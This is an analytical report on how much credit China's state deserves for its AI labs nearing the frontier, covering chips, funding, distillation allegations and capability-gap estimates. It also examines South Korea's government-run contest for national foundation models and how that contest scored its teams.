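Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Shenzhen and Guangdong authorities set up in 2018, worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters that they released in April 2021. They trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, years before American export controls forced anyone to use domestic chips. The benchmark comparisons in their paper cover versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the smaller one beat an earlier Chinese model of the same size on most tasks. This ranks PanGu-α only among Chinese models of 2021 and gives little evidence of how it compared with the frontier. PanGu-α was more important as a demonstration of domestic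 chips.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, opened in 2020. In June 2023 it presented InternLM, a model with 104 billion parameters built with SenseTime and two universities. InternLM did better than ChatGPT on several Chinese exam benchmarks and worse than GPT-4. The laboratory has since done strong work on science and on models that handle images. But for the language part of its Intern-S1 model, released in July 2025, it used Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a private company.

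The state laboratories contributed more through people. The 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the design Zhipu's models are named after, lists BAAI and Tsinghua as its authors' institutions. Its authors include Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, and Tang Jie. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua researcher who led a different part of Wu Dao, co-founded ModelBest, which makes small language models for phones and other devices.

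Two of the six developers in the table have founders who worked together on a state-backed project two years before ChatGPT made language models popular with investors. This is the best evidence that the 2017 plan, or at least the official enthusiasm that followed it, helped produce frontier labs. BAAI, which was set up after the plan, gave academics computing power and a reason to train very large models.

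BAAI probably brought Tang's group to large models a year or two earlier than it would have got there alone. Tang's laboratory existed long before BAAI, Zhipu was founded two years before Wu Dao, and Yang already had an international reputation from his doctoral work. When Tang's group trained a GLM model with 130 billion parameters in 2022, Zhipu provided the computing. BAAI played no comparable role in DeepSeek, Qwen or Doubao.

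### More deals with state investors

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to figures Lazarus reports from the data firm PitchBook. The increase began just after the State Council published the 2017 plan, which very likely contributed, since it made AI a priority for officials at every level.

The count is a poor measure of what the state paid for, though. It includes any deal that a government-linked investor joined, so DeepSeek's June 2026 round would count the same as one funded entirely by the state. PitchBook also seems to miss many small deals, since Beraja and colleagues traced government money to far more AI firms than its annual numbers add up to. Part of the rise in the count may come from better coverage.

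State investors became more important partly because they stayed while other investors were leaving. Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 and only $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024. PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told Lazarus that the state invests in the sectors it can most readily address. She named semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware, but not companies that train language models.

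State-backed developers have not clearly done better than those without state backing. The Chinese press called six start-ups "AI tigers": Baichuan, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan in 2024 from a group that included government funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, but has since fallen well behind on general-purpose models and turned to medicine. StepFun has had Shanghai state money since 2024 and is still competing. DeepSeek had no state money and overtook all six. These are only a handful of companies, and state funds may have picked weaker firms to begin with, as Beraja and colleagues found for AI firms in general. But DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory could reach the frontier without state equity.

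### Universities, electricity and Microsoft

The strongest argument that the state helped these labs, at least indirectly, is that the public universities Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang trained Liang, Tang, Yang and much of their staff. DeepSeek preferred to hire young graduates of Chinese universities over experienced people from abroad. Without decades of public spending on science education, High-Flyer would have had few people to hire. Most of that spending came before the State Council's 2017 plan, however, and most of the people who reached the frontier in 2024 had already chosen their subject by then.

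Cheap electricity is a weaker argument, at least for training. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run used roughly 4.2 million kilowatt-hours. At half a yuan each, these would cost 2.1 million yuan, or about $0.3 million. That is around 5% of the total, so a government that halved the electricity price would have saved DeepSeek less than 3%. Electricity matters more for companies that serve hundreds of millions of users every day or run less efficient Chinese chips.

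Subsidised computing has probably helped small firms more than the leaders. Cities including Beijing and Shanghai have given start-ups vouchers that pay part of their computing bills. But High-Flyer owned its cluster, and Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the largest data centres in the country. MiniMax owns no training cluster and rents from commercial cloud companies, some in Singapore. Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers. These companies seldom wanted the underused government centres described earlier.

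China's internet censorship may have helped its AI labs more than deliberate government support did. China blocks Google's search engine, Facebook and YouTube, which left the domestic market for online advertising to Chinese companies. ByteDance and Tencent later spent some of the resulting profits on AI. The government blocked these services to control information, and no AI plan mentions the policy as a tool. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Chinese companies also won markets that were open to foreigners, as Alibaba did against eBay in the mid-2000s.

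Foreign companies also trained people who went on to lead Chinese labs. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998 that trained much of the industry. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, was its first director, and Ma Wei-Ying, who set up ByteDance's AI lab, worked there. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, was a senior Microsoft scientist, and Zhou Jingren, who oversees Alibaba's work on Qwen, also spent years at the company. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to run its model research.

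Microsoft went to Beijing largely because Tsinghua and Peking University were there, so public universities deserve part of the credit for its lab. But the people the lab trained learned how to run industrial AI research from an American company, nearly twenty years before the Chinese government published a plan for it.

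## How close is China to the frontier, and how much credit belongs to the state?

In the second half of 2026, estimates of China's gap to the frontier ranged from a few weeks to nine months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at about 3% and called it the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. The more careful measurements, from the middle of the year, put the gap at four to six months.

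That is a short lag for companies with roughly a tenth of their American rivals' computing power, and people disagree about how they kept it so short. State support is one explanation, though probably not the main one.

### What the testers measure

scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, was about five months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed models, whose parameters are not public, by four months on average. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is roughly a comparison of China and the United States.

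Kimi K3 looks better on the Artificial Analysis index, which is closer to a plain average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The leading score in August was 63. On AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks involving thousands of files, K3 came second to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. K3's chess-style rating was 1543 and Fable 5's was 1574, which on the usual scale means Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons between them.

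K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, although Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes it as 40% cheaper. If the 40% refers to the price per unit of text, K3 must have used at least two-thirds more text than Opus 4.8 to do the work.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, includes private tests that developers can't have trained on. It converts the results into an ability score with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

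P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. On this scale, two very good models with similar average scores can differ greatly in ability.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind on hacking tasks, where CAISI (2026) found it level with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on such tasks but was still far behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of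 its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on 20.

Kimi K3's results vary widely by subject. The Decoder reports that it was the first Chinese model to top a web-design ranking based on human preferences. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. An index that gives more weight to web design would show a smaller gap than one that gives more weight to mathematics.

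Developers' own figures also tend to be more favorable than outside tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks K3 also does better on benchmarks than in practice, and puts it at least four months behind and probably six. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from the same model that China had caught up. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mathematics and hacking results.

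### The gap since 2023

The gap in scores between American and Chinese models has shrunk. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and 2.7% in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, using its own measure, found that the gap averaged 10–15% over the year before May 2026, then fell to 9% that month and 6% in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports.

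The narrowing of the gap looks less steady when measured in months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the lead over China had fallen from more than a year to less than three months.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Gap |
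|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Under 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The gap can also widen for months at a time. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model of July 2025 scored 145.3, as did Alibaba's next flagship in September. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. These scores are effectively equal, since the error margins are about three points either way. Meanwhile, American scores rose from 147.4 for xAI's Grok 4 in July to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

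Release timing explains part of this. If a developer's models arrive L months behind the frontier and it releases one every T months, its lag grows from L on release day to L + T just before the next release, for an average of L + T/2. A developer that starts five months behind and releases every six months is therefore eight months behind on average. Testers usually examine a model soon after its release, which makes the developer look closer to the frontier than it is on average. But because several Chinese companies release at different times, the national gap is smaller than any one company's.

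The gap is larger still when unreleased models are counted. eWeek reported that Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, said the gap may be widening because American companies hold back many of their models.

### Homegrown and borrowed capability

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing, talent and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. Only the homegrown part can count for much in the Chinese state's favour.

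The state's strongest claim to credit is for talent, because public universities trained most of the founders and their staff. Its claim based on research output is weaker. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, by Stanford's count, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026). Cheap power and computing vouchers probably mattered little to the leading labs.

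Private researchers also made advances. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. A text of 100,000 tokens requires up to 10 billion comparisons. If the model first picks out the 10,000 most relevant tokens and compares each token only with those, the number falls to 1 billion. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says Chinese labs found algorithms with savings of about that size because they had less computing power. If so, American export controls deserve some credit for the efficiency of Chinese models.

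By Epoch AI's estimates, training Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 took about 1% of the computing that xAI used to train Grok 4, yet Qwen3 scored only two points lower. Epoch's researchers consider Grok unusually inefficient, so this comparison exaggerates Alibaba's advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It used about 14 times as much computing as Qwen3, by a speculative estimate, and scored almost five points higher.

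### Published methods

Chinese labs relied mostly on methods invented elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Once one lab succeeds, its competitors know the result is possible, which saves them many failed experiments.

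The essay argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research computing. The leaders can copy too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

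Open weights spread in China more through competition than through state instruction. DeepSeek and Alibaba set the example, and DeepSeek had no state investors at the time. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Open releases let Chinese developers build on each other's work, as the state's own Shanghai laboratory did with Alibaba's Qwen.

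### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers (and the reasoning, if available) and trains its own model on them. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

Distillation works well up to a point. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also needs relatively little data. Epoch's essay says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train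 V3. But these tokens are used late in training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, and good examples for that stage are scarce.

American accusations of distillation have grown. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies alleged that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also said that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million.

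Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports an allegation that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Awareness would earn the state much less credit than directing the campaigns would. A government that knowingly lets its companies continue has helped them a little, but it hasn't planned or paid for the result.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. In talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The two answers are in tension, since using a standard technique is hardly evidence of self-reliance. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents,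 and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

Even people who agree that distillation happens disagree about how much it matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and both sides have an interest in the answer they gave.

Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation can probably make a lab's computing go several times as far, but not ten times. For a rough calculation in months, suppose the leader's effective computing (chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year. A rival with a tenth as much is then twelve months behind. If distillation makes the rival's computing go four times as far, the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.5 and the lag to log₁₀(2.5) = 0.4 years, or about five months. That is close to what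 the testers found in July 2026.

The match may be a coincidence, because the growth rate and the fourfold saving are both guesses. But it makes the American official's view plausible as an explanation for the size of the gap, even if Chinese labs did most of the work of building the models. Distillation can't explain everything, because teaching a model to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error that a lab has to do for itself. A lab that only copied would also struggle to come first at anything, and Moonshot came first in web design.

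Distillation is limited because companies can refuse to sell access to their best models. A country that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to overtake it.

### Chips

The Chinese government has tried hardest with chips, but chips still hold back the country's AI developers. The "Big Fund" for semiconductors raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, 687 billion, is more than eleven times the size of the national AI fund.

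Meeting a government target can be weak evidence of China's own capability. The ministry's action plan for 2018–2020 called for a data-centre chip capable of 128 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. In August 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, which managed 256 trillion, though at its rated 310 watts it fell a little short of the efficiency goal. But China could not manufacture the chip itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC made it, and in 2020 American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

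Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

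Much of China's share came from Nvidia despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Trade records give some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

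So the chip programme has probably contributed little to the models that brought China near the frontier. Its defenders can reply that chipmaking takes decades, and that export controls, which also block the best manufacturing equipment, would have left China with almost nothing if the state hadn't started early. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. The programme is best understood as insurance, because it has given China a domestic supplier to fall back on, though one nowhere near able to replace Nvidia.

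China may soon need the insurance more. Chinese labs have used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

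By the formula above, releasing models every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as before. The lag would probably grow by more than that, since less computing also means weaker models. The effect depends on enforcement, and smuggling suggests that some Chinese companies will find ways around the rule.

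### The American comparison

The United States reached the frontier without a national output target for AI, but with government support. Its defence research agency has funded AI since the 1960s, and the National Science Foundation has paid for university research for almost as long. This funding produced knowledge and trained people decades before anyone could sell the results. China's equivalent is its spending on universities, which did more for its labs than the 2017 plan did.

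Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to The Next Web. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money. Beraja and colleagues traced $184 billion of government venture capital to AI firms by mid-2023. If the funds invested that over ten years and kept the same pace in 2025, they would have added about $18 billion that year. China's total would then be around $31 billion, about a ninth of the American figure. This estimate favors China because it relies on a broad definition of an AI firm. Neither country's figure includes what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own profits.

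Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI firms make about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it harder for the Chinese firms to pay for the next generation of models themselves, so they may rely more on the state as training gets more expensive.

Much American spending went toward discoveries that followers could then learn about through papers, open models and distillation. Following is cheaper than leading, with or without a government plan, so the spending figures do not prove that Chinese policy is nine or 23 times as efficient.

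### Who gets the credit

Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, expect industrial policy to speed China's AI progress even though some of the money is wasted. In *Full Stack* (2025) they also argue that Beijing cares more about raising productivity across the economy than about a race to general AI, meaning systems that match people at most intellectual tasks. This fits both the ministry's 2017 product list, which had no general-purpose language model, and the newer AI Plus policy, which aims to get the rest of the economy to use AI. Judging the government by China's distance from the frontier may therefore hold it to a goal it did not have.

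Others think China's AI industry grew from the bottom up and the 2017 plan merely recognised it. Triolo and Webster came close to this view when the plan appeared. The histories of the face recognition firms and DeepSeek mostly support it, and Zhipu is the main exception.

The two views mostly concern different years. The bottom-up account explains 2023 to 2025, when a clever lab could build a surprisingly strong model with 10,000 imported chips. RAND's forecast covers a later period, when developers will need far more chips and may have to buy them at home. If Chinese labs keep up using domestic hardware, the state will deserve much more credit than it does now. If they fall behind for lack of chips, the state's most expensive AI-related programme will have failed when private companies most needed it.

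Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that the state has also held the industry back, which both accounts tend to leave out. They describe cycles in which leaders tighten control over companies when they feel confident about the economy and the country's technology, and loosen it and offer support when they feel vulnerable. In April 2021, during a period of control, the market regulator fined Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The fine was about as much as the national AI fund can invest in four years.

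## What did South Korea's AI targets produce?

China's government set output targets, and the Chinese labs that came close to the frontier relied mostly on private money. In 2025 South Korea's government took a more direct approach by setting a target for model performance, choosing five teams and supplying them with chips and data. A year later, the best Korean model scored a quarter lower than the leading American models on the Artificial Analysis index. The judges had eliminated the company that built it, and officials were preparing a second, far more expensive programme.

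### What the first two plans delivered

In its 2016 programme, the government promised only to spend money, so it could keep that promise without producing any particular result. The programme's most visible result was the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Seven companies, including Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor and Naver, founded it that year with 3 billion won each. Their combined 21 billion won equalled about 2% of the 1 trillion won the government had announced. The institute stayed small. Naver, LG and the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT later trained large language models in their own laboratories, and the institute led none of the teams that the government chose in 2025.

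The 2019 strategy had bigger numbers that are harder to check. The government promised an economic effect of up to 455 trillion won by 2030, more than a fifth of South Korea's 2019 GDP. This effect is the difference between the economy with AI and the same economy without it. Nobody can observe the economy without AI, so even in 2030 no statistic will show whether the promise was met.

South Korea's goal of ranking third in digital competitiveness can be checked against the yearly table from the Swiss business school IMD. Korea rose from tenth in 2019 to sixth in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 15th in 2025. A country's AI industry rarely gets that much worse in a year, so the ranking probably reflects IMD's survey and its other indicators as much as Korean technology.

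The state did deliver training and data in these years. It began funding graduate schools of AI in 2019, starting with KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University, and from 2020 it paid companies to collect and label large public datasets. These programs probably helped the later laboratories find staff, but how much is guesswork because Korea already had strong engineering schools.

### What Naver and LG built on their own

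Korean companies built very large language models well before the government asked for any. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, presented HyperCLOVA in May 2021. It had 204 billion parameters, more than the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Naver trained it mostly on Korean text. LG opened a central AI laboratory, LG AI Research, in December 2020 and said it would spend more than $100 million on the work over three years. Its first EXAONE model, with 300 billion parameters, followed a year later.

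Both models came after the 2019 strategy, so timing alone doesn't rule out crediting the state. The main evidence against it is that Naver paid for HyperCLOVA from its own profits, as Alibaba and ByteDance did for their models in China. Naver earned those profits in a market that was open to Google. HyperCLOVA was about the same size as PanGu-α, which Huawei and a Chinese state laboratory had released a month earlier, but far smaller than Wu Dao 2.0.

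South Korea's government recruited AI leaders from companies, whereas in China a state-backed project trained some of the later founders. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister since 2025, had run LG AI Research. Ha Jung-woo, who became the president's senior secretary for AI, had led AI research at Naver. The government drew on expertise that companies had built when it designed its contest.

### How the contest works

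The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, known in Korea by the abbreviation "Dokpamo", in June 2025. On August 4 the ministry chose five teams, led by the large groups LG and SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The internet company Kakao, KT, KAIST and two smaller firms, Konan Technology and Motif Technologies, applied but were not chosen.

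According to the Asia Business Daily, the ministry offered each selected team that needed them 512 of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors (GPUs), or 1,024 of the older H100. It also bought 10 billion won of training data for the teams to share, provided 20 billion won of broadcast video, and gave each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help hiring researchers from abroad.

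The data support therefore came to 44 billion won. Adding the 157.6 billion won set aside to lease GPUs gives 201.6 billion won, which matches the total of about 200 billion won ($136 million) in The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*. Part of the leasing money went to two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which won the contracts to supply the GPUs. They therefore rented chips to the state and received no GPU support for the first year.

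Each round lasts about six months. The teams train new models, the ministry evaluates them, and one team is supposed to be eliminated, until two remain. The ministry resets the performance goal for each round to follow the best foreign models. Under the original plan, the two finalists would each have had 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

This was substantial support by 2024 standards. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on a weaker Nvidia chip. If a B200 does about twice as much work per hour, 1,000 of them could repeat that training in roughly two months. But a laboratory also needs computing for experiments, and by 2026 the best models were well ahead of V3.

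### January 2026: the best-known team goes out

The five teams showed their first models on December 30, 2025. SK Telecom's A.X K1 was the largest, at around 500 billion parameters. LG's K-EXAONE had 236 billion and reached 104% of the benchmark performance of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

By that comparison, LG had already exceeded the 95% goal. The comparison was generous, because gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for free, was weaker than the models it sold. A government that sets a target as a share of "leading global models" has to say which models count, and that choice can affect the result more than any single training run.

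LG won the first round easily, with 90.2 points out of 100 against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. It earned 33.6 of 40 points for benchmarks, 31.6 of 35 from outside experts and all 25 from a panel of 49 AI professionals who tried the models on websites built by the teams. All 49 are unlikely to have given LG top marks, so the ministry may have given the best team the full 25 points and scaled the other teams' scores to match.

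Naver was eliminated under a different rule. The ministry required every team to train its model from scratch, starting with random weights and using its own architecture and data. Naver's HyperCLOVA X OMNI handles text, images and sound, and it included open-source video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into numbers a language model can process. The licences allowed this, but the ministry said that was not enough because Naver had not retrained the encoders from newly initialised weights.

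The rule supports independence, because a country that relies on borrowed components may lose access to the next version and learns less about how to make them. But it also makes it harder to get close to the frontier quickly. Developers elsewhere, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build on other companies' open models. The Korean teams had to catch up without that option, which their strongest competitors had.

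NC AI was also eliminated, leaving three teams instead of the planned four. The ministry invited applications for the open place. Naver declined to reapply, and Motif, which had lost in August 2025, won the place in what the press called a relegation playoff.

### August 2026: the top scorer loses

For the second round, the ministry replaced part of its own test battery with the Artificial Analysis index. Motif had been in the contest for only about half a year. Its 314-billion-parameter model beat the other three by a wide margin on the index but came last overall. Motif asked the ministry to publish the full results, and the other teams agreed. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports them.

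| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, raw score | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Index, points out of 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Government benchmarks, out of 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel, out of 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI professionals, out of 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
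| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The index counted for 25 of the contest's 100 points, and the ministry divided each model's index score by four. Motif's 47 became 11.75 points and LG's 31 became 7.75, so Motif's 16-point lead on the index became a 4-point lead in the contest. Claude Opus led the index with 63, so no model could have earned more than 15.75 of the 25 points.

If the best Korean score had instead earned the full 25 points, with the others scaled in proportion, LG would have received 25 × 31.0 / 47.4, or about 16.4. By our calculation, the totals would have been 80.3 for both SK Telecom and Upstage, 79.0 for Motif and 77.6 for LG, so Motif would have advanced instead of LG. LG's perfect mark in January suggests that the ministry scaled scores to the best team's in that round. If it did, Motif lost its place because the method changed.

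The ministry gave user ratings and the index 25 points each, but user ratings had more influence on the result because the teams' scores were further apart. The best and worst teams were 5.0 points apart on user ratings and 4.1 apart on the index. The expert panel had the most points, 35, but its scores differed by only 2.4.

The contest formula also gave no specific credit for meeting the national goal. A model that reached 57 on the index, roughly the 95% mark, would have earned 14.25 points, 6.5 more than LG. A team could lose that lead on the expert and user panels, where Motif scored 7.2 points below LG.

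### Was it right to weigh usability so heavily?

The ministry said that Motif's technology was outstanding but that low marks for usability and practical use contributed to its elimination. Officials justified the weighting by saying that Dokpamo was meant to help Korean AI companies grow and to widen the industry around them, and was never intended as a simple ranking contest. Bae told the National Assembly in October that the project was meant to expand the use of AI in industry and the public sector as well as to produce a world-class model. The ministry also said that it had settled the criteria with the teams and that none of them objected to the final draft.

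It is fair to count usability, because a state that pays for a model nobody wants to use has wasted its money, and benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what a model is like to work with. The user ratings were also consistent across the two panels. On a scale of 1 to 5, the 49 start-up chief executives on the professional panel gave Motif an average of 2.8 and the other teams between 3.6 and 3.9. The 185 members of the public gave almost identical averages.

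The ministry's usability test is easier to criticise. Panel members judged AI-powered websites that the teams supplied, so they were rating the website as well as the model, and a telecoms company with millions of customers has more practice at making websites than a start-up. Motif complained that famous names could have influenced users if they knew who had built each model. A blind test with the same plain interface for all four models would have addressed both problems with little extra effort.

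Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, accept that a national project should check whether technology turns into real services. But they worry that 60 of the 100 points depend largely on human judgement, so outsiders can't verify the result unless the ministry discloses its criteria and conversion methods in detail. The ministry published much of this information nine days after announcing the result. By then Bae himself had said that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

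### How far behind the Korean models were

Motif's score in August was about ten points short of the 95% goal. The closest American rivals to Claude Opus were Anthropic's Fable 5, with 62, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with 61.

Motif's 75% of the leading score overstates the programme's results, because Motif is no longer in it. The teams that the state continued to support reached 59% (Upstage), 56% (SK Telecom) and 49% (LG) of the leading score. Each scored less than two-thirds of what China's Kimi K3 had scored a month earlier.

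LG had the lowest index score of the four but ranked ninth in the world for avoiding invented facts, according to Han and Kim. SK Telecom's model did very well on mathematical olympiad problems and Korean-language tests. The Korean companies may have good models for particular uses, as the ministry says, but they do not have frontier capability by the government's own chosen measure.

Capability rose during the contest, but it is hard to say by how much because the ministry changed its tests between rounds. LG's models grew from 236 billion parameters to 750 billion in about eight months, and SK Telecom's from around 500 billion to 688 billion. Both companies could have paid for this themselves and had trained large models before. The contest probably hurried them, partly by making their results national news.

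The support is more likely to have changed what Upstage could do. It was the only team to ask for help with all three of chips, data and hiring, and as a start-up it had the least money of its own among the three survivors. It finished ahead of LG. Motif complicates the argument for both sides. It became the best Korean developer on the index after six months with state support, but ministry officials had passed it over a year earlier, when they chose firms partly on their technical capability. Officials were wrong about Motif at least once, either when they first turned it down or when they later dropped it.

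### A second programme

At the August results briefing, the second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said that a growing number of people wanted to move away from the contest format. Sharing a limited budget among several companies was not going to produce a frontier model. The timing was poor, because the ministry had just told three companies that they had won another round, with about 1,000 GPUs each at a cost of 40 billion won per team.

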